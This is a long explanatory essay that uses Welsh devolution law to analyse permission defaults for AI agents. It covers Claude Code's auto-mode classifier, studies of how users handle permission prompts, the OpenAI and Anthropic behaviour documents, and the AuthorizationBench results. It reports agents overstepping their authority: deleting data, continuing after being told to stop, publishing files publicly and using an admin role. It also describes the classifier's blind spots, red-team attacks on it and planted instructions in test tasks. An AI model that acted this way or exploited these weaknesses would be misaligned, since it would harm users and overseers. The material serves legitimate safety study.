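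In 2013 the UK Parliament abolished the board that set minimum wages for farm workers in England and Wales. The Assembly wanted to keep such a system, so it passed the Agricultural Sector (Wales) Bill. The Attorney General, the UK government's chief legal adviser, asked the Supreme Court to stop it. He argued that the bill was really about employment and industrial relations, which the 2006 Act did not list among the Assembly's subjects. But the Act did not list employment as a general exception either.

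The Court upheld the bill unanimously in July 2014. It held that "agriculture" means the whole industry, including its businesses and workers, not only growing crops and keeping animals. The bill aimed to support that industry by regulating its wages, so it related to agriculture. It could also be classified as an employment law, but the Act required only that a bill relate to a listed subject. Parliament had not written an exception for bills that also related to other subjects, which was in effect what the Attorney General was asking for.

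### When one act has two descriptions

The Welsh ruling shows that one act can belong to several categories on a list, since lists usually name subjects or types of action. Simple sets of granted and forbidden actions leave this out. A bill under the 2006 Act needed only one description that was on the list of powers, whereas under a reserved model one description on the list of reservations can be enough to defeat it.

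Suppose a settlement assigns every subject to either Wales or London, with farming going to Wales and employment to London, and that a bill can fairly be called either a farming law or an employment law. If Wales has a list of powers, the bill is valid because it is about farming. If Wales has general power and London has a list of reservations, the bill is invalid because it is about employment. The Welsh legislature can therefore do less under the apparently more generous default, even though the division of subjects is the same.

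Courts soften this by considering a law's purpose. In 2012 Imperial Tobacco challenged a Scottish law that banned cigarette vending machines and the display of cigarettes in shops, arguing that it concerned the sale of goods to consumers, a reserved matter. The Supreme Court upheld the law because its purpose was to protect public health. But laws with mixed purposes are still at risk under the reserved model. Lord Hope explained that a law with two purposes would normally fail if one of them related to a reserved matter, unless that purpose was merely consequential.

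Judges could also read the Welsh list narrowly, so overlap helped Wales only when a bill fit a listed subject well. In 2015 a majority of the Supreme Court rejected a bill that would have made companies and their insurers pay for the treatment of people with asbestos diseases. The Assembly had power over the "organisation and funding" of the health service, but the majority did not think this let it impose new liabilities on companies for old wrongs.

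The woman's agent faces the same ambiguity over the invoice, because paying it counts as both clearing the inbox and spending money. If her note permits clearing the inbox and doesn't mention spending, the agent could argue that one permitted description is enough. If the note gives the agent general power but forbids spending, that one forbidden description rules out the payment. Someone who writes a list of permissions should therefore say whether an action must be permitted under every relevant description or only one. Requiring permission under every relevant description is better for actions that are costly or hard to undo.

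### Why Wales changed, and what it got

A commission chaired by Paul Silk, a former clerk of the Assembly, had recommended the reserved model in March 2014, four months before the farm wages ruling. It thought a list of what the Assembly could not do would be clearer to legislators and the public, and would let the Assembly legislate with more confidence and less risk of ending up in court. The UK government would have to justify each power it wanted to keep. Wales would also have a system closer to those of Scotland and Northern Ireland.

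The record in court gave the commission some support. By early 2015 the Supreme Court had heard challenges to three Welsh bills before they became law, but to no Scottish bills at that stage since 1999. But opponents had challenged several Scottish laws after they passed. Scotland's shorter list of reservations may also explain part of the difference.

The UK government accepted the recommendation, and then had to decide what to do with the many subjects, such as employment, that the 2006 Act had neither granted nor excepted. If Parliament had simply turned the old exceptions into the new list of reservations, all those subjects would have passed to Wales. The government did not want this, so it added them to the list. The first draft of the bill, in October 2015, contained so many reservations and restrictions that ministers paused it and shortened the list.

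The schedule of reservations in the Wales Act 2017 is still long, at about two hundred numbered paragraphs. Some reservations are to be expected, such as defence and the currency, but others cover Sunday trading, dangerous dogs and hovercraft. The House of Lords Constitution Committee warned that the length and complexity of the reservations could cause confusion and more litigation, two of the problems the new model was meant to solve.

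Critics in Wales also complained that their legislature would lose powers. The clearest losses were in subjects that the old law had not mentioned, where the Assembly's powers had been open to argument. The new Act reserves employment and industrial relations, with an exception that preserves the Welsh law on farm wages. The Assembly could keep the result it had won in 2014 but could not use the same reasoning to set pay in other industries. In 2017, before the new model came into force, it passed an Act that disapplied parts of a UK trade union law in Welsh public services, which it would have had no power to do a year later. It also had to get its bill on a minimum price for alcohol past its first vote before April 2018, because the new list reserves the sale and supply of alcohol.

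Wales also gained powers under the 2017 Act, including authority over its own elections, speed limits and the licensing of onshore oil and gas. A comparison of its powers before and after the Act therefore reflects the contents of the two lists as much as the change of default.

### One default, two lists

Wales has an advantage over the radio cases as evidence about defaults, because the country, the legislature, the final court and the test of purpose stayed the same when the default changed. In the three federations all of these differed, as did the wording of every relevant clause. In Wales, a matter that was on neither list before 2018 and is on neither list now has moved from forbidden to allowed solely because the default changed. If a new technology fits none of the reservations, the Welsh legislature may now regulate it without first finding a listed subject to attach it to.

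The UK government deliberately kept the number of such matters small by looking for them and reserving those it wanted to keep. We therefore cannot tell from Wales what happens when only the default changes. To test that, Parliament would have had to reserve exactly what the Assembly could not do before, except for matters nobody had thought of, and change nothing else. Even that would have been difficult, because the farm wages case had just shown that the old boundary depended on how judges described a bill.

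Since 2018, Scotland and Wales have had the same default but different lists of reserved matters. The Scottish Parliament can legislate on policing, most criminal law and the courts, while the Welsh one largely cannot, mainly because England and Wales share a legal system and the UK government wanted to keep it. The two parliaments' powers therefore differ more than Wales's own powers did immediately before and after its default changed.

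The Scottish Parliament has a general power to legislate, but courts can still read the limits on that power broadly. In 2022 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Parliament could not legislate for an independence referendum. The Scottish government's law officer had presented the argument that the vote would be only advisory and so would have no legal effect on the union with England, which is a reserved matter. The Court answered that a referendum on ending the union plainly relates to the union, whatever the vote's immediate legal effect.

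A company that switches its AI agent from a list of permissions to a list of prohibitions is likely to repeat the Welsh experience. Its security staff will review everything the agent could not do before and forbid whatever worries them. If incidents then rise or fall, the company won't know whether the new default or the new list caused the change. It could find out more by running both versions on the same tasks with identical lists, so that they differ only in how they treat unlisted actions.

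## Default-deny in agent software and the request for permission

Judges usually learn that a public body has exceeded its powers only after it has acted. With software, the check can come first, because an agent has to go through another program to delete a file or send a message, and that program can block the action. Telling the model to be careful is a weaker safeguard. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

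### Fail-safe defaults and least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommended default-deny for computers that many people share. Under "fail-safe defaults", one of its eight design principles, the system refuses access unless someone has specified when to allow it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to list a permission, somebody soon complains that they can't do their job, but if the administrator forgets to list a prohibition, the system lets people in and the mistake may go unnoticed.

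Their principle of least privilege limits the size of the grants. Every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A system can follow one principle and ignore the other. For example, a default-deny system blocks nothing if an administrator has granted every permission to everybody.

A third principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every attempt at access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies it to each tool call, an agent's request for another program to do something. The paper points out that an agent can hold a valid credential without having authority for the particular request, just as the saved card doesn't authorise paying the plumber.

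Agents make least privilege harder to apply. A conventional program's code fixes which calls it can make, but an agent decides its steps as it works and may learn that it needs one file only after opening another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) concludes that the initial permissions have to leave room for useful discovery while limiting what the agent can do with what it finds.

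Official advice in 2026 still applies the old principles. Researchers and officials who met in Singapore in May agreed that an agent should have only the tools it needs for its current task, that this scope should change with the task, and that the agent should need explicit authorisation to get more. They also accepted that nobody can approve every step in a long chain of actions, so they recommended that humans decide at set points, chosen by how risky and how reversible the action is, and less often once an agent has proved reliable.

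In the same month, six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) lists privilege first among the risks specific to agents. In its notice of publication, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told organisations to introduce agents in stages, keep them to low-risk tasks and enforce strict privilege controls with human oversight.

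According to Insurance Business' *Five Eyes warning*, the guidance calls for both fail-safe defaults and explicit "do-not-do" rules. Although default-deny already blocks whatever hasn't been granted, explicit prohibitions are still of some use because people write grants that are broader than they intended and approve things when an agent asks.

### One tool call through Claude Code

Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, runs commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out the ones whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

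Claude Code first checks a command that deletes a branch against the user's own rules, which can allow it, forbid it or require Claude Code to ask. Until August 2026, if no rule covered the command, Claude Code usually showed a permission prompt and waited for the user's answer.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) changed this on several subscription plans. From 14 August, new sessions on those plans would start in "auto mode", in which a second model, instead of the user, reviews the commands. People who had set a different default kept it, and Enterprise customers still had to opt in. On 22 October, Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps the following week.

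In Claude Code's auto mode, an action skips review if it uses one of a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, or if it matches one of the user's narrow allow rules. Edits to files inside the project's folder also skip review, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. Deleting branches on a server is none of these, so the command goes to the classifier, a language model that permits or blocks it.

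The classifier first gives a one-word answer, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking, and most commands pass at this stage. If the answer is to block, the model rereads the same material and reasons step by step. It compares the command with more than twenty block rules, which cover actions such as irreversible deletion, disabling logs and pushing changes past a review. It then checks a short list of exceptions, and then whether the user authorised the action. Auto mode would block the deletion of the branches because the request was vague, the loss would be permanent and the user may have meant only the branches on her own machine.

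When an action is refused, Claude Code tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer way without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running unattended, it shuts down instead, which treats the lack of an answer as a refusal.

Unlisted actions therefore no longer share one default. A shell command that matches no block rule will normally run, even if nobody has mentioned it, but one that would destroy data needs evidence of consent. This is close to what the calculation about old storage disks supported, which was one default for actions that could do little harm and another for actions that could do serious harm.

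### What counts as the user's consent

Under the classifier's instructions, whatever the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction to go ahead. In another case from the incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar-looking name on a shared cluster. The user had authorised a cancellation but hadn't picked that job, which could have belonged to a colleague.

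Read literally, the rule is much narrower than American agency law, which lets a human agent take unmentioned steps incidental to the task. An agent that needed consent for every step it chose could hardly open a file. The rule works because the list of harmless tools and the exemption for project files allow small steps before consent is considered. The result is roughly that permission for small steps can be implied but permission for large ones must be express, with Anthropic's block rules determining which steps are large.

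To judge whether a user consented to an action, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results from tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent couldn't argue, for example, that the user had "implicitly approved" something earlier. The classifier did worse on the company's test set of overreach when it also received the explanations and results. It missed the least overreach when it received only the agent's commands, but then it also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

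The restriction means that if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never typed that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a system listing or made it up.

Authority can also grow when one agent gives work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction as a user message, so anything in it would look fully authorised. Claude Code therefore runs the classifier at the handover, while it can still compare the instruction with what the user said. The same comparison would have stopped the inbox agent from moving money out of savings to pay a bill.

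Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Auto mode let 17% of them through, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. In other cases it treated a single earlier approval as permission for the next action of the same kind. The company tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. If an agent has paid three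 plumber's bills and been thanked each time, that might justify paying a fourth, but a single approval is weaker evidence, and the classifier has no reliable way to determine how much evidence is enough.

Anthropic now applies a "hard deny" to actions with the worst outcomes, such as sending code or passwords to an outside address. The classifier should never approve these actions, even if the user asks, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

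### How users undo default-deny

Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that people must follow before they get access, meant to give a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed. A permission prompt is a prescript, and it protects the user only if she makes that judgement.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it gave in an earlier post. This doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a careful reader would also approve nearly all the commands if nearly all were harmless. Anthropic contrasts this figure with the 39% of plans that users reject when the agent presents its approach before starting. That suggests people do read some requests, though a user may reject a plan because she wants a different design rather than because it is unsafe.

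Many users have gone further and removed the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. This mode is default-permit, except for actions the model refuses to take. Across all users, 62% have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Others have kept the prompts but written permissions so broad that few commands trigger a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands, and Anthropic put the growth at about five percentage points every five weeks. Five per cent allowed any command. Another 43% allowed every command that starts with the name of an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, including one that deletes files, so this rule has almost the same effect as allowing any command. It turns a list of grants into a general power, as the last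 entry in India's Union List does. A user who added the rule to stop repeated prompts about small scripts may not have realised this.

Auto mode suspends these broad rules, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules will always be incomplete, so a user could still have a broad permission that the software treats as narrow.

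Both kinds of workaround are predictable when the default requires permission too often. Saltzer and Schroeder's last principle was "psychological acceptability", which means that protection should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. They also said that a mistaken refusal is safe because someone will notice it. But a developer who notices forty unnecessary prompts in a morning may switch off all prompts, which leaves the system unsafe.

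### People and the classifier as reviewers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure how well people read permission prompts. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

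The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the classifier had permitted. By subtraction, both allowed 110. Requiring approval from both a tester and the classifier would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, if the testers had behaved the same way.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, the decline in attention as people answer one request after another. Fatigue explains only part of their high approval rate, because they approved about five out of six dangerous commands even at the start. They may already have had the habit of clicking "yes", or they may not have recognised the danger.

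Anthropic was measuring its own product, and it presented the results as grounds for changing the default. Unlike people doing ordinary work, the testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than an owner would be, but they also knew it was an evaluation, which tends to make people more careful. The post doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused during the study, which matters because a reviewer who blocks everything would catch every dangerous command. The dangerous commands were also obvious, whereas in the 52 earlier cases an agent had been trying to help and the user's wishes were harder to read.

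Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database. Such harm appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different projects or habits. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary ones.

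Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested the classifier with artificial attacks, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. On new attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the updated classifier caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the classifier catches an agent that oversteps while trying to help.

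The internal examples are of that second kind. In one, an upload to a company drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked both attempts. In the first, as with the locked disks, the agent tried an unlisted route because the listed one had failed.

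The study's two catch rates are almost the same as those of the careless and careful reviewers in the arithmetic about deleting old disks, where asking the careless one was seldom worth it. The similarity doesn't make the classifier equivalent to a careful human reviewer. Anthropic said that anyone who really did read every command would arguably be worse off with the classifier's first version, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Auto mode compares favourably with people as they usually behave, and especially with the quarter of sessions that had no checks at all.

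### Rules written in advance

If people judge badly in the middle of a task, having them decide beforehand might help. Yan tested this with 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, covering an inbox, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

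One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven cases of overreach. Each person in the third group began by setting four standing rules, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

People with standing rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who decided case by case (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people who had the model's help, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

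This happened because participants left most of the decisions to be made during the day, and then said yes when asked. Of the 140 rules they wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, the user had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

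| Overreach action | Approved when deciding every action | Approved under an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport about the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Buy $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly about travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

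Part of the gap in the table arises because people who had chosen "never" for a category got no prompts about it, which leaves the more permissive people in the right-hand column. But that can't explain all of it, because 60% of the overreach still went ahead in the standing-rules group as a whole, including people whose rules blocked the action, against 40% in the group that decided every action. Yan can't say why. People who have already set up rules may treat whatever gets through as pre-checked, but the study didn't test that.

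Strictly speaking, an action the user has approved is within the agent's authority. A traveller who buys the $12 insurance when the assistant offers it may want insurance, but Yan's measure counts this as a failure because the original task didn't include it. Some approvals do look like lapses, though. Before the simulation, participants had said how they would want the assistant to handle several kinds of action. In 56 cases, a person who had answered "never" later got a prompt for that kind of overreach, and in 24 of those cases the person approved it.

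Broad categories made a firm rule difficult for some of these people. "Never spend money" would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the airport ride that the user had requested. But every action in the script involving private data was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing legitimate there, yet 23 of the 35 still chose "ask". Choosing "ask" postponed the decision, which was reasonable because they didn't know what the day would contain when they wrote the rule.

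The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. They didn't reliably save time over a single day once the time spent writing them is included, although the savings could build up over months. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much protection they had.

The study was small and simulated, and nobody could lose real money or data. Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later than the others, which weakens the random assignment, though the result was much the same among the 94 people from the original allocation. The study also doesn't test unlisted actions well. Five actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically, but all were harmless parts of the task, like looking up the travel time to the airport.

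In the group that had the model's help, the model flagged all seven cases of overreach, but people still approved 46% of them. If the software had refused every flagged action outright, as auto mode initially does, it would have stopped all seven. It would also have stopped three of the eleven required actions, including the ride to the airport. An agent that can ask again or find another way may recover from such a refusal, but the airport ride has no obvious substitute.

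### What narrow permissions cost

A company can remove the permissions that a task doesn't need instead of reviewing commands one at a time. An agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, and this protection doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how much this helps at an invented company with six departments. The study used 600 written tasks, each labelled with which of fifteen possible permissions it required.

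Companies commonly give an agent every permission that an employee in the same role might ever use. Noyan scored the resulting exposure by adding up the permissions, with the riskiest counting three times as much as the safest. Limiting each agent to its department's role cut exposure by 27.9% compared with granting everything. Adding a small model that predicted which permissions each task needed increased the reduction to 84.4%. Granting a risky permission required higher confidence in the prediction than granting a safe one, which is a numerical version of the sliding scale from *Entick v. Carrington*.

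On the 100 tasks set aside for testing, the small model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21. A general-purpose model did so in 11, but it granted unnecessary permissions in 42 tasks, compared with 23 for the small model. Noyan had decided beforehand that a system fit for use should withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and grant permissions with a precision of at least 0.90. None of the settings met both conditions. The 84.4% figure is also somewhat inflated, because it counts necessary permissions that the small model wrongly removed as exposure eliminated.

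Fixed prohibitions did worse. Noyan derived bans on dangerous combinations of permissions from the company's written policy. Used without the model's predictions, these bans removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the exposure in three departments and blocked 6% to 31% of the legitimate work there. Used with the predictions, they added no measurable benefit. Parisel's warning about harmless permissions that become dangerous together may still be right, but a ban on holding both also stops people who need both for an ordinary task. Noyan suggests enforcing such bans while the agent is working, when the software can detect whether the agent actually combines the permissions.

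Narrow permissions also need upkeep. The small model learned from 500 labelled tasks, and a company whose work changes would presumably have to keep adding more. Anthropic describes sandboxes, which confine an agent to a closed-off part of the computer, as safe but demanding, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs a network connection breaks the isolation. Its customer Garner Health adopted auto mode for all 550 employees partly to stop relying on hand-written lists of permitted commands.

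To enforce a user's rule "never delete anything", software has to identify which tools delete things. Yan built a program that does this from each tool's name and description. In a simulation, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have covered, and stopped 4% of the tools it should not have stopped. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the first figure to 11% but raised the second to 7%, counting the extra questions as stops. A user's list of rules may therefore be exactly what she wants and still leave gaps, because the program has misclassified a tool.

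The second stage of Anthropic's two-stage classifier reduces wrong blocks but misses more real overreach. The quick first stage alone wrongly blocks 8.5% of harmless commands and misses 6.6% of overreach. Adding the slower second stage cuts wrong blocks to 0.4%, measured on 10,000 commands from the company's own staff, but raises misses to 17%. The second stage therefore prevents about 810 wrong blocks for every 10,000 harmless commands. If one command in a thousand were overreach, which is only a guess, it would also let through about one more overreaching command.

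On these figures, the second stage is worthwhile if the extra miss does less damage than 810 wrong refusals. A wrong refusal usually means one retry, perhaps a few seconds. Overwriting a colleague's week of work would do more damage than all 810 together, so the slower second stage would not be worthwhile if most overreach were that serious. But users can undo much overreach, and wrong blocks would also use up the limit of twenty and send the user back to the prompts that she had learned to click through. That would happen after about 235 commands with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both.

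Even with an error rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 commands would have a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong refusal if the errors were independent. Customers seem to tolerate this. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although the more productive teams may have been the first to adopt it.

On 11 August 2026, three days before the new default took effect, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised people to avoid giving agents broad access or decision-making authority, and to have a human review and approve what the agents do. The testers' results suggest that human review does little good if the human has to approve everything. Review could work better under the agency's other condition, that agents do only low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, because a person with few serious questions to answer has more attention for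 each. Nobody has shown how far people's judgement recovers when prompts become rare. In Yan's study, the group with standing rules got the fewest prompts about overreach and approved the largest share of them.

Yan proposes ways to ask users less often while leaving the decision to them. If a user keeps approving messages to the same colleague, the software could suggest a rule that covers only that colleague. For actions that are easy to reverse, it could start a short countdown and go ahead unless the user cancels. The software would then treat silence as approval instead of refusal. That would be convenient for moving a newsletter to another folder, but if it also applied to payments, the agent would pay the plumber while the woman was still on the plane.

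## What developers tell their models about silence, and how agents behave

A permission prompt or a classifier can only stop what an agent tries to do. Whether the inbox agent tries to pay the plumber depends on its model's disposition, which the developer shapes in training. Anthropic and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, have each published a long document on how it wants its models to behave. Like the drafters of a constitution, both companies had to decide what should happen in cases they hadn't thought of.

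### OpenAI's "remaining power"

OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024, with six rules and ten default behaviours. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) says that, subject to the rules, the document "explicitly delegates all remaining power" to end users and to the developers who build products on OpenAI's models. If the two disagree, the developer prevails. For example, if a developer has told the model to tutor schoolchildren using only hints, a pupil can't get the full solution by ordering the model to ignore its instructions.

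This is a residual clause, but it divides power among people and gives none to the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) gives the model's own messages no authority. The clause settles who may instruct the model on a matter the rules don't cover, but not what the model may do without instructions. Federal residual clauses have a similar limitation, since they mostly choose between governments. In the inbox agent's case, the woman already had the power to decide about the plumber's bill, and the clause leaves that power with her.

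The 2025 version adds a third recipient of the remaining power, "the system". This is OpenAI's name for rules that it can vary by product or by the user's age and that developers and users can't override, so the company now keeps part of that power. OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026. The changes announced in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mostly concern teenagers, false premises and honesty about what a model can do, and none mentions this clause.

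Defaults rank below the fixed rules and apply until someone changes them. Some, such as truthfulness and objectivity, change only on explicit instruction. Context can be enough to change others, such as tone, so a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed it to swear. American judges draw a similar line when they accept implied authority for small powers but require clear language for large ones.

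### Permissive about speech, cautious about action

The Model Spec is close to default-permit for speech. Most of the rules that nobody can override are prohibitions, and OpenAI says it adds one only when it considers the rule necessary for the whole range of people who use its models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without needing specific permission to discuss tobacco, and it breaks the rules if it first makes the user justify the business ethically.

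OpenAI is more cautious about actions. It tells models to take extra care with tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. It warns, for example, that an assistant told to "clean up my desktop" might delete all the files. To avoid this, the model should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. If two of OpenAI's most fundamental rules conflict, the model should do nothing.

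This falls short of default-deny, because OpenAI also expects an agent to fill in the details of a vague request itself. Its guidance on side effects lists considerations that the model has to balance against finishing the task quickly and well: avoiding irreversible actions, keeping actions in proportion to the goal, preventing bad surprises and favouring approaches that the user can undo. This is much like the threshold calculation without the numbers. Paying the plumber would probably fail this test, since money is hard to recover and the payment would be a nasty surprise if the woman disputes the bill.

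It makes sense to treat speech and action differently because a person normally decides whether to act on a model's words. A user can discard a bad business plan, but a payment takes effect as soon as the agent makes it. The exceptions are words that are dangerous in themselves, such as instructions for building a weapon, and OpenAI covers those with fixed prohibitions.

### Why OpenAI wrote so much down

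OpenAI argues that even a capable model needs more than a short goal such as "be helpful and safe", because intelligence can't settle which trade-offs to make when people's values differ. It says a rule this short would leave all the decisions to the model and give people outside the company nothing specific to argue with. A model rarely knows a user's full situation, so detailed guidance makes its guesses more predictable.

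OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution together with case law. A constitution can't anticipate every case, so governments also need clarifications and rulings, and OpenAI wants the Model Spec to provide both. Its worked examples serve as the rulings. Each gives a short request near a difficult boundary, a reply that follows the rules, and usually one that breaks them.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. In a court, opposing parties argue about something that has already happened, and a judge who didn't write the law decides. OpenAI writes both the rules and the examples, and the model must apply them alone in the middle of a task. The company also keeps the number of examples small. It accepts that explicit rules will never capture everything that matters. It expects trust in more autonomous systems, which meet unlisted actions most often, to depend increasingly on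 dispositions such as respecting the scope of a task and avoiding bad surprises.

### Anthropic's reliance on judgement

Anthropic relied on disposition from the start in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. The constitution has a short list of absolute limits that no user or developer can lift. For instance, Claude must never help anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties, help attack a power grid or produce sexual material involving children. Anthropic leaves most other matters to Claude's judgement, and explains at length the values and priorities that should guide Claude.

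Anthropic's main reason is that rules fail in situations their authors didn't foresee. It also worries that training a model to follow a rule even where the rule serves no purpose may teach the model to care more about protecting itself than about helping people. It concedes that firm rules are more predictable and harder for a manipulative user to argue away, so it keeps them for the worst outcomes. These rules restrict only Claude's own actions, so Claude can always obey all of them at once by refusing to act.

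The constitution comes close to giving a rule for actions that Claude's instructions don't cover. Claude should stay within the scope of what its principals have asked and authorised, and should not take high-stakes actions on its own that they have prohibited "or would have prohibited if asked". When no rule covers a high-stakes action, an agent therefore has to predict whether its principal would prohibit it. American agency law uses a similar test, based on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants.

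The constitution doesn't specify how confident the agent must be in its prediction. Anthropic does say that asking is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action. An agent that can't tell whether the woman disputes the plumber's bill should therefore ask before paying it.

### Testing agents where the instruction runs out

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes, so the documents are poor evidence of what agents do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents' behavior with a benchmark, AuthorizationBench.

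The researchers began with 44 real cases of an agent exceeding its authority, taken from online forums, news reports, legal and policy documents and research papers. For each case, they wrote a "contract" containing the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task and one or more actions that count as overreach. The agent sees only the instruction. They expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of temptation.

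Each task contains some pressure to overstep. The instruction may be vague, an urgent item may sit next to the ones the agent should handle, or the proper route may take more steps than a shortcut. In some tasks, a planted document contains instructions to do something the user never requested. The test environment doesn't block the forbidden action, but the agent can always finish the task without it. The agent can consult a simulated user, who answers questions, approves proposals that fall within the task and refuses the others.

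Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. That made 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Another model judged the results and agreed with a human checker about overreach in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. Across configurations, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

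| Model | Overreach at low effort | Overreach at high effort | Runs in which it asked the user before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 30% |

Overall, agents overreached about as often at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%). But with more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more, and both changes were statistically significant. Extra reasoning can help an agent notice a limit, but it may also help it find a reason to go further.

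A model's tendency to overstep also depends partly on the harness, the software around it. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two of the harnesses and in 18.9% in the third.

Agents' ability to do the work didn't predict their restraint. They completed 92% of the tasks and overstepped in 19.1% of the runs they completed. Some overstepped and still failed. In one run, a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a sales target in its workspace, a folder set aside for the task. It searched the user's home directory outside that folder, read a private finance file and ran out of steps before finishing. Like the agent with the locked disk, it went beyond the task's limits when the obvious approach didn't produce an answer.

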